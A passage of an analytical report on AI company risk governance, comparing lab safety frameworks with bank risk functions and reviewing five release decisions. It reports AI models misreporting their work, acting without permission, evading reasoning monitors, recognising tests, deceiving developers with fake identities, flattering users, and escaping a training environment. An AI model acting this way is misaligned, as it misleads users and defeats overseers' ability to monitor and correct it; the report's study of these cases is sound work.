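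In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to adopt measurable thresholds linked to risk. The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers for clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, with a safety margin in case an estimate is wrong or a safeguard fails. Nearly all the companies SaferAI studied scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public opinion on how much risk to tolerate.

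Without a limit to point to, anyone who wants to stop a release is in a weaker position. A risk officer can argue only that the danger seems too great, and the chief executive can reply that it seems acceptable.

### Standards that depend on rivals

Several companies reserve the right to take a competitor's behaviour into account. OpenAI's exception for cases where a rival has weaker safeguards was still in force when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence. In 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision to its framework that lets it justify a release partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the danger from competitors' models.

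Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival built a dangerous model without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. If it did so, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The 2026 policy still allows Anthropic to argue that it would add little risk, but requires the extra approval from the board and the trust.

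Meta defines a dangerous model partly by comparison with other models. SaferAI criticised its 2025 framework because the highest risk level applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model no more useful to attackers than a rival's might never reach that level. The April 2026 framework keeps this test for releases but adds another for development. A model also counts as critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, even if it would not uniquely enable one.

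The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified its new policy similarly. But Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company lowers its standard, it also lowers the baseline for the others.

A drug company could not use such a clause to sell a substandard batch on the grounds that a competitor's tablets are just as weak. But the competitor can't legally sell them either, because the regulator holds both companies to the same standard. AI developers have no common limit on how dangerous a model may be, so the clauses are partly a response to missing regulation.

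Rules that depend on how dangerous rivals' models are also make a risk officer's job harder. To judge whether a rival's model is equally dangerous, the officer needs to know how well the rival's safeguards work, and outsiders often can't tell. A product team that wants to launch has an incentive to assume those safeguards work badly. Under an absolute limit, the officer could focus on the company's own model, which the company can test.

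### Where AI companies go further

Banks normally keep their policies for approving new products internal, while many AI developers publish the equivalent in their safety frameworks. However, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no framework of their own.

Some developers also publish evidence that their products could be dangerous. For major releases, OpenAI promises to describe the tests it ran, their results and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic's policy calls for a new Risk Report every three to six months. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, and few manufacturers would warn the public so quickly about an unfinished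 product.

This openness is limited because the developer usually controls what outsiders learn. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The Future of Life Institute also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of their outside testers, and that OpenAI completed some external tests only after staff had been using the model widely. Even a frank report may come too late to change a decision, whereas a risk officer can object while the company is still deciding.

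Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside bodies power over their boards, a trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit at OpenAI. In an ordinary company, only shareholders have comparable power over the directors. The trust and the nonprofit may be better placed than a chief risk officer to resist a chief executive, but they don't test the product team's claims day to day.

| Standard practice | Usual practice at AI companies | Notable exception |
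|---|---|---|
| A chief risk officer leads an independent risk function | No established central risk function or risk officer | Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, though not one independent of research |
| The risk function challenges proposals, and the company records its objections | Management seeks advice when it chooses | OpenAI has a permanent Safety Advisory Group, which management can overrule |
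| The board sets a tolerance with a probability and a severity | The company describes severe harm but gives no acceptable probability | None of the twelve companies SaferAI studied |
| Competitors' failures do not excuse breaking a safety standard | Several leading companies may take rivals' models into account | Anthropic needs approval from its board and trust when this plays a major role |
| Internal audit checks the first two lines | The framework gives internal audit no role | Microsoft makes its framework subject to internal audit |
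| A board committee oversees risk | The framework names no such committee | OpenAI's committee can halt a release, and Naver's board or risk committee makes the final decision |
| Product approval policies stay inside the company | Leading American developers publish their safety frameworks | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published none by June 2026 |
| Shareholders elect the directors | Shareholders elect the directors | A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's |

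## What happened when finished models were held back, or released despite doubts?

What a company does when a finished model worries its own staff matters more than its published rules. Outsiders know enough about five cases since 2019 to compare them. In three, the company held the model back, and in the other two it released the model despite reviewers' doubts. As far as outsiders can tell, management made the decision in all five cases, and no independent risk function blocked a release.

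### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit with no product to sell, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. It published the weights of a small version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's own researchers had not seen anyone misuse the model, but after reading its output they worried that people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI did not say who had decided to withhold it.

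OpenAI gave up almost no revenue by delaying release, but it lost some goodwill among other researchers. Many accused it of seeking publicity or complained that they could not check its results.

OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, working with outside researchers in the meantime. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories. The full model's stories scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By the time it released the full model, two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

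Only OpenAI had the full model for about six months, and its eventual release probably added little danger. Releasing the model in stages still made sense, because OpenAI could stop before publishing a larger version but could not take back one it had already published.

### Bard

Google was under much more commercial pressure when it launched its chatbot Bard in 2023. OpenAI's ChatGPT had become hugely popular within weeks, and Microsoft was adding similar technology to its search engine. Google announced Bard on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

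The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of the chatbot Bard the month before because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Bloomberg reported similar complaints from other staff who had tried Bard. One wrote that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death.

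Accounts differ on what happened to the reviewers' objection, but in both the reviewers had no vote on the launch. The New York Times' sources said that Jen Gennai, who led the reviewers' team, removed the recommendation against launching from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should proceed, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and listed more risks. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

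By releasing Bard when it did, Google avoided a longer wait in a market where it was already behind. It is unknown whether the release harmed users, though no injury from Bard's advice has become public. Google opened Bard to more than 180 countries in May, but the European Union launch was delayed until July after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google's own reviewers, whose concerns were different, had been unable to delay the release.

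If the newspaper's sources were right, the executives who approved Bard may never have read the original recommendation, much as the NASA officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that engineers still objected. The European banking rules might not have prevented this, because they protect objections by the head of the risk function. At Google, junior reviewers objected, and the head of their team reportedly changed their recommendation.

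### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Before the launch, some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The New York Times later reported that members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the updated model went too far in flattering users and prolonging conversations.

The other evidence was favourable. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It gave the favourable results more weight than the impressions of a few people and launched the update. In its published account, OpenAI says only that "we" made the decision.

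The update reached all users by 25 April. The updated model praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened another reward that had limited flattery. The A/B test had a similar fault, because people who enjoy flattery tend to prefer a model that flatters them.

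The April update embarrassed OpenAI and harmed users for several days, though nobody has measured how much. Families have since sued the company over the suicides of people who used GPT-4o, but at least one of those people died before the update, so it cannot have caused all the deaths.

In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI called the launch a mistake and changed its rules:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability, invented facts and a bad personality can now block a launch.
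- The company promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.
- It planned to test for sycophancy and to give more weight to people who try the model by hand.
- Some users would be able to volunteer to test a model before its launch.

The second change matters most for a risk function. In April 2025, a tester's remark that a model felt wrong had to outweigh good scores. Under the new rule, the same remark could be enough to stop a launch, but only if the executives who hear it agree, because OpenAI did not give the testers a veto.

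### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 rested on much harder evidence. Its researchers raised the alarm after the model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The researchers also tested whether the model could turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. It did so 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

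Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit flaws. The review was less conclusive about how much Mythos improved on existing methods of finding them. The jump was therefore real, although some of the early publicity may have overstated it.

Anthropic has not named the people who made the decision. It said in its report on the model's tests that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. The policy's thresholds did not cover this kind of hacking ability, so management acted on a danger outside its formal rules. The people involved deserve credit for that, but a risk officer who could only enforce the policy could not have blocked the release.

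The company gave up revenue from a public launch and promised its selected partners up to $100 million in free use. How much revenue it gave up is unclear, because it may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The limited release gave the partners time to repair their software before criminals had a comparable tool.

Two months after the limited release, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic judged these safeguards good enough, but the American government soon overruled it and made it withdraw the model until July. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary on AI policy, attributed the withdrawal to security fears and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval.

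### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed the release of one version of Astra, its most capable line of models, before it shelved another. In August 2026, it warned about the first Astra's hacking ability, expanded its testing, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

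OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the plan. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained them to the press.

The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing long tasks without help. It also wrote better and was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. But Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which retells the newspaper's interview with Jain, describes two ways it had become worse. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when that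 might be unsafe.

These faults are closely related to the improvement. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more work, but some obstacles are deliberate, such as a password the user never gave it. Jain told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that there was a trade-off between staying within authorised limits and avoiding laziness, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within limits. OpenAI has not published the model's scores or the bar.

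OpenAI has not said who made the final decision. Its Preparedness Framework gives release decisions to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee, so Jain may have made the decision or advised Altman on it. Even if Jain made it, the decision did not come from the second line, because a safety head whose staff design the safeguards belongs to the first.

The announcement came at a bad time commercially for OpenAI. Its annual conference for software developers began the next day, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the announcement. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train later versions from it, so it did not have to write off everything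 it had spent.

OpenAI also had another model to sell. The day after the announcement, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives Sol's results on two safety tests, in which lower figures are better.

| Safety test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
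|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get round a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

The new Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both tests but much better than the model it replaced, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest and less obedient than its predecessor. OpenAI may therefore have been judging whether each new model was at least as safe as the one before it. That would be a sensible minimum, but how much safety it ensures depends on how safe the previous model was. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Jackson recounts that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts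 to argue against accurate security reviews.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the launch nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier update and a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The scrapped update was not due until October, so customers waited only weeks. The new version was also cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work.

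According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend). But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

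Failing to mention an obstacle is milder than misreporting one's actions, but both mislead the user about the work. OpenAI blocked GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it had become less honest in its reports, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which also showed some decline in that area. The second decline may have been much smaller, or the new safeguards may have made up for it. Without the scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra improved enough to meet the standard or OpenAI judged it more leniently.

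Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the model but should not have been the one to decide. A company gains so much from having the best model on the market that it may decide differently next time, and its rivals may be less careful. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. He responds to the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity by saying that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

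OpenAI had other reasons to look careful that week. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model had escaped its offline training environment and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Whatever OpenAI's standard for release was, it would have been hard to defend launching a model known to exceed its instructions a few weeks after that escape.

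### Who decided, and by what standard

| Case | Did an independent risk function decide? | Had the company set criteria beforehand? | Known part of a board committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | No published criteria | None |
| Bard | No, senior executives did | General AI principles, but no published pass mark | None |
| GPT-4o update | No | Yes, but none for sycophancy | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No sign of one | Yes, but they did not require this decision | None |
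| GPT-6.1 Astra | No sign of one | A required alignment test, with no published pass mark | Not public |

At Google and OpenAI, the people who doubted Bard and the GPT-4o update could advise but not decide. The researchers who worried about GPT-2, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra may have had no more formal power, but management agreed with them. There is no public case of an internal risk officer blocking a model that the chief executive wanted to launch.

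The strength of the evidence may partly explain why some models were held back and others were released. Anthropic could count 181 working attacks, while OpenAI's testers in 2025 had only an impression. GPT-2 is an exception, because OpenAI withheld it based on little more than a forecast of misuse. But OpenAI was then a nonprofit that lost almost nothing by waiting, whereas Google feared for its search business. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of better evidence from that of weaker commercial pressure.

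OpenAI's criteria became more formal between 2025 and 2026. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The company also began to require safety cases. These rules make reviews harder to skip, but the people who apply them still have to decide what counts as a pass.

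The same document says that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. It does not say whether either body considered GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee had the formal power to halt that release, but management may have done so before the committee needed to act. If so, the committee might still have influenced the decision, because executives have less reason to seek approval for a release they expect it to refuse.

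Holding back a model usually meant delaying it. The full GPT-2 came out after nine months, a model of Mythos Preview's class after two, and a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra in less than two. No company in these cases lost the whole value of its training run, so the choice was closer to the three-month wait in the earlier examples than to writing off a $2 billion model. Hosted access also limited the harm from releasing a model that should have been held back, since OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days.

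### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample because of how they became public. Outsiders learned about the testers' doubts over the GPT-4o update because it failed so visibly that OpenAI had to explain itself. If users had liked the update, the testers' remarks would probably have stayed internal. The objections to Bard came out because employees talked to reporters.

The public record can make a company's reviewers look far more accurate than the evidence supports. Suppose reviewers object to 20 launches. Management stops five and approves the other 15, three of which go badly enough to make the news. Outsiders hear about only those three objections, so the reviewers seem to have been right every time. Yet only three of the 15 launches went wrong, and nobody can know what would have happened if the other five models had been released.

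Companies also choose which delays to announce. They can get credit for caution by explaining why they held back a famous model, but they have little reason to mention a model that customers never expected. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested became public only through a lawsuit. Some public delays are hard to interpret, as when OpenAI twice postponed its open-weight model, or when Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private for reasons that may have been commercial.

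Even a well-documented decision to hold back a model leaves open the most important question, which is what would have happened if the model had been released. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can count the accidents it would have caused or the useful work it would have done. If OpenAI published the model's test scores and the names of the people who decided, outsiders could judge only how it made the decision.

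## Should the risk function have the power to block a release?

Studies of banks give some support for a strong risk function whose head answers to the board. They also suggest that appointing a chief risk officer does not always make a company safer. None of these studies tested a veto, so the case for giving one to an AI company's risk function rests mainly on arguments about incentives.

### What the bank studies found

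The most encouraging evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), which studied 72 listed American banking groups that together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, it scored each bank's risk function on an index with six components. Four were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

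Ellul and Yerramilli compared this index with each bank's tail risk, which they measured as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. That fall was typically 4.7%. When they compared banks with one another, a score one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth) went with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. The difference was 13.2% when they compared each bank with itself over time. The typical fall would therefore be about 4.4% or 4.1% instead of 4.7%. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored one standard deviation higher beforehand had 10.6% lower tail risk.

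This is a correlation, and Ellul and Yerramilli are cautious about claiming a cause. A cautious bank may both avoid dangerous investments and pay its risk officer well, in which case paying the risk officer more would do little for a reckless bank. They found that the banks with the worst losses in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the next decade and did not strengthen them any faster, which fits this explanation. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences in culture, but a bank may respond to a recent scare by cutting its risks and promoting its risk officer at the same time. After further statistical tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that such responses could not explain the whole result.

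Whom the risk officer answers to may also matter. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) compared how 372 American banks were run in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for differences such as size and capital. The average bank's shares lost 38%. Banks with a risk officer on the executive board did no better than others, and neither did banks with a dedicated risk committee.

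Aebi and colleagues also knew whom the risk officer reported to at 85 mostly larger banks. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors did significantly better in the crisis, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. But the first group had only seven banks and the second only six, so a few unusual banks could have produced the result. They also could not reliably test whether the reporting line caused the difference.

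Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a more worrying conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They studied how the 157 largest American banks used derivatives between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's debt. Many banks had appointed chief risk officers after regulators tightened the rules around the turn of the century. According to the University of Toronto's account of the study, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivative, such as credit derivatives. They were no more likely to use traditional kinds such as futures, so a general enthusiasm for derivatives can't easily explain the pattern.

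Pernell suggests that risk managers lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and regained it by promising to raise profits for a given amount of risk. Other managers may also have become less careful because someone else seemed to be looking after risk, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. This result is also a correlation, and a bank that planned to trade more complicated derivatives would have had a good reason to hire a risk officer first.

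The closest thing to an experiment came from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. Because the law forced the change, a bank's own caution is a less likely explanation for any difference.

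They found no clear effect. Their summary of the final version, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), reports 120 statistical tests. In 3% of them, risk was significantly lower after the change. It was significantly higher in 14% and not significantly different in the other 83%. The tests overlap heavily, so the 14% is weak evidence that risk officers do harm, but the results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

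These findings are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a risk officer, on their broad definition, so the banks differed mainly in the officer's rank and pay and in the work of the board committee. Dodd-Frank couldn't make reluctant banks listen to the risk officers it required them to appoint. Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that other aspects of risk management may matter more than having a risk officer or committee.

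Banking Dive reports that Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion in assets, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. The bank collapsed in March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments. But a bank that goes months without a risk officer probably neglects risk in other ways too, so its failure is weak evidence of what an officer would have achieved.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

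The bank studies measure losses to a bank's shareholders, whereas the worst harm from a frontier model would fall mostly on outsiders. A bank's risk staff can also compare their forecasts with daily gains and losses and correct their methods. An AI company's risk officer might go a whole career without seeing the kind of disaster the job exists to prevent. And a bank's risk officer can turn to government supervisors, who can examine the bank and ask why managers ignored a warning, while few AI companies face similar supervision.

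Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures a risk officer's standing, which only roughly indicates whether their objection would stop anything. A senior officer without a veto may have more influence than a junior one with a veto nobody expects them to use.

The result about derivatives may apply best to AI companies, because it concerns how risk officers behave rather than what banks sell. An AI company's risk officer also needs the respect of colleagues who want to launch products. One way to earn it is to become known for finding ways to approve launches. This is useful when it leads to better safeguards, but it could also lead an officer with a veto to approve almost everything.

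### The case for a veto

Ellul and Yerramilli set out the basic argument for a powerful risk function, drawing on earlier work about bankers' pay. Traders and executives can earn large bonuses by taking risks that usually pay off but occasionally ruin the bank. Investors and regulators can't easily tell the resulting profits from those earned through skill, so they can't fully restrain this risk-taking. The risk function therefore needs enough power that the people earning the bonuses can't ignore its measurements.

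An AI executive is in a similar position. An executive who launches a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster will look right 99 times out of 100. The executive gets the credit for those launches, and each success makes the risk officer's warnings less persuasive.

Commercial pressure is probably greatest when a model is finished. The company has paid for the training, customers may be expecting a launch, and every week of delay gives rivals time to catch up. Campos and colleagues argue that senior managers are likely to put deadlines ahead of safety without an independent risk executive to challenge them. Advice is easiest to ignore at this point. Neither Google's reviewers before Bard nor Thiokol's engineers before Challenger could stop the launch.

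Campos and colleagues also warn that staff at each level of a company have reasons to report good news, so the leadership may receive only a small fraction of what it needs to know about risk. If a launch requires the risk officer's signature, an objection can't simply be left out of a summary for the chief executive, because the product team must resolve it or appeal openly.

A veto can work without anyone using it. A product team that needs the risk officer's consent has a reason to ask early what evidence the officer will want, while changes are still easy to make. If the officer can only advise, the team may do better to wait until the launch is close and then argue that it is too late to change anything.

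People who favour a power to stop dangerous projects disagree about who should hold it. The Columbia investigators favoured independent engineers. For AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a company's board or a regulator, and Jackson suggests governments. Campos and colleagues would require a halt whenever safeguards fall short, but would not let the chief risk officer make risk decisions.

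### Would a veto blur responsibility?

That last position reflects a common worry that two people who must both approve a launch can each blame the other if it goes wrong. American Banker's *Don't Bank Too Much on the Chief Risk Officer* quotes Warren Buffett, who built Berkshire Hathaway: "If Berkshire ever gets in trouble, it will be my fault." The article argues that a bank's chief executive must personally understand and approve every significant risk in the bank's strategy, even if specialists help with the mathematics.

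Moral licensing makes the worry more serious. Engineers who know that a risk officer will check their work may test it less thoroughly themselves. If the product team used to catch 90% of serious faults and the risk function catches half of what remains, 5% get through. If the team relaxes and catches only 80%, the company is back to 10%, where it would have been without a risk function. (These figures are invented.)

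A company can reduce the problem by stating what each person is responsible for. The executive who proposes a launch would remain responsible for all its consequences, even if the risk officer consented to it. The risk officer would answer for the quality of the assessment and the reasons for each refusal. NASA divides responsibility for risks to life in a similar way. Internal auditors could also record how many faults the product team missed, so its managers could see whether the team was becoming careless.

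This doesn't fully answer Campos and colleagues. An officer who has signed off on a launch has some stake in its success and may be slower to report problems afterwards. Having different people monitor the model after release would help, though a small company may not have enough qualified staff.

### Would the risk function block too much?

Risk officers have a personal reason to refuse a release whenever there is doubt. They may lose their jobs and reputations if they approve a disastrous model, but if they delay a harmless one for three months, they will rarely hear from the patients or scientists who could have used it.

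In the earlier example of a model that might do $600 billion of harm, waiting three months cost the company $1.8 billion in safeguards and lost earnings and cost users $3 billion in lost benefits, for a total of $4.8 billion. The delay prevented $9.6 billion of expected harm. Suppose a delay prevents that much harm when the risk officer's objection is correct and none when it is mistaken. The veto is then worthwhile on average only if more than half of the officer's objections are correct.

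If the possible harm were $60 billion and the probabilities stayed the same, a correct objection would prevent only $0.96 billion of expected harm, so even an officer who was always right would cost more than the veto saved. It therefore makes sense to limit the veto to catastrophic risks and let the product team decide about lesser faults, such as clumsy writing or occasional wrong answers.

The company can also require the officer to estimate the cost of a delay, issue any refusal by a fixed date, and say what evidence would reverse it. The board could later compare the officer's forecasts with what happened. But a forecast of what a release would cause can't be tested if the release is blocked, so the board would have to rely partly on smaller predictions, such as how long an outside red team would take to defeat a safeguard.

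In the derivatives study, chief risk officers seem to have allowed too much risk. Aebi and colleagues describe one reason. Before the crisis, banks were earning returns on equity of around 30%, and a risk officer who insisted on caution would have left shareholders with less than they could get from a rival. An AI risk officer may feel the same pressure in a boom, especially if paid partly in company shares. Excessive caution is a danger, but a board that guards only against it could end up with a risk officer who never blocks a release.

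### Can the risk function judge what it did not build?

If the risk function relies on the builders' explanations and test results, its veto may add little. Ellul and Yerramilli raise a similar possibility about banks, where even a sophisticated risk team might not keep up with how quickly traders can change the bank's exposure.

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) expects independent reviewers to be hard to recruit. An experienced auditor from another industry may know little about AI and be used to worrying about lawsuits and bad publicity, not mass casualties. An AI specialist may not learn auditing quickly enough. Schuett doubts that anyone has all the right qualities and recommends hiring some of each.

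However, the risk function only needs to test the claims made about a model, which may take less knowledge than building one and can draw on outside help. With its own computing power, it can repeat important tests instead of just reading about them. The company could also move researchers into the risk function for two or three years, provided their pay doesn't depend on launches and they don't review their own projects.

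Some uncertainty about a model's safety will remain, so the company has to decide which side must prove its case. If the product team must show that the model is safe, the risk officer can refuse the release because the evidence is unconvincing, without finding a particular fault. This helps an officer who knows less than the builders, but it also makes unnecessary refusals more likely. If the officer must show that the model is dangerous, lack of expertise becomes a much bigger handicap. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden and couldn't prove that a cold launch would fail.

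### What if a rival releases anyway?

The marginal-risk argument applies here too. A company that blocks a model may lose customers without making anyone safer, because a competitor can release something equally dangerous a month later. The company may also lose the income it needs for safety research.

Even a short delay can help if defenders use it to repair software, as Anthropic's partners could with Mythos Preview. A month's delay would help much less against a biological weapon.

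The argument about rivals' models concerns where the company should set its standard, and it doesn't settle who should apply it. A board that thinks those models matter can tell the risk officer to take them into account. Somebody must still check whether the rival's model is as dangerous as the company's own and about to be released. The product team has an interest in believing both, so an independent opinion would be especially useful here.

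### Internal use and theft

A model can be dangerous inside the company even if its release is blocked. If the veto covered only releases, the company could still give the model to its own engineers and use it to build the next one. It would have a reason to, since internal use would be one of the few ways left to benefit from the training. Campos and colleagues point out that an aircraft becomes dangerous mainly when it flies, whereas an AI system may escape its developers' control during training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers before anyone had decided to release the model.

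The power to block a release has to cover internal use as well. Internal use is harder to administer than a launch, because engineers may use a model thousands of times a day and no risk officer could approve each use. The officer would instead have to set conditions, such as which teams can run the model, whether it can reach the internet, and who monitors it. Some testing must continue even under a strict ban, because the company can't learn how dangerous a model is without running it.

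A veto also can't stop thieves from stealing a model that has already been trained. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance per year of copying the model's weights, and stolen weights would give criminals a 6% chance per year of causing a disaster. The yearly risk from theft is then about 0.3%. If hosted access would add another 0.4%, blocking the release lowers the total from 0.7% to 0.3%. To reduce it further, the company would have to improve its security or delete the weights. Campos and colleagues want outsiders to audit a developer's security before anyone relies on it.

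### Doing the work before training

Many of these problems become easier if the company does most of its risk work before the final training run, as Campos and colleagues recommend, while the launch is distant and there is time to build strong security. They propose that developers choose two kinds of measurement in advance: key risk indicators, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and key control indicators, such as how often attackers get past the safeguards. The developer then sets the level of protection required when a risk indicator reaches a given threshold. In an invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking test, may need a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%.

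Any two of the risk tolerance, the danger level and the required protection determine the third. A company that keeps its tolerance unchanged and can't improve its safeguards has to limit what the model can do. Campos and colleagues think companies are often in this position, since they have few effective safeguards against the most serious risks. They also compare the tolerance to a budget that a company can divide among abilities. A developer that wants its model to be better at programming might accept more risk from hacking and less from biology.

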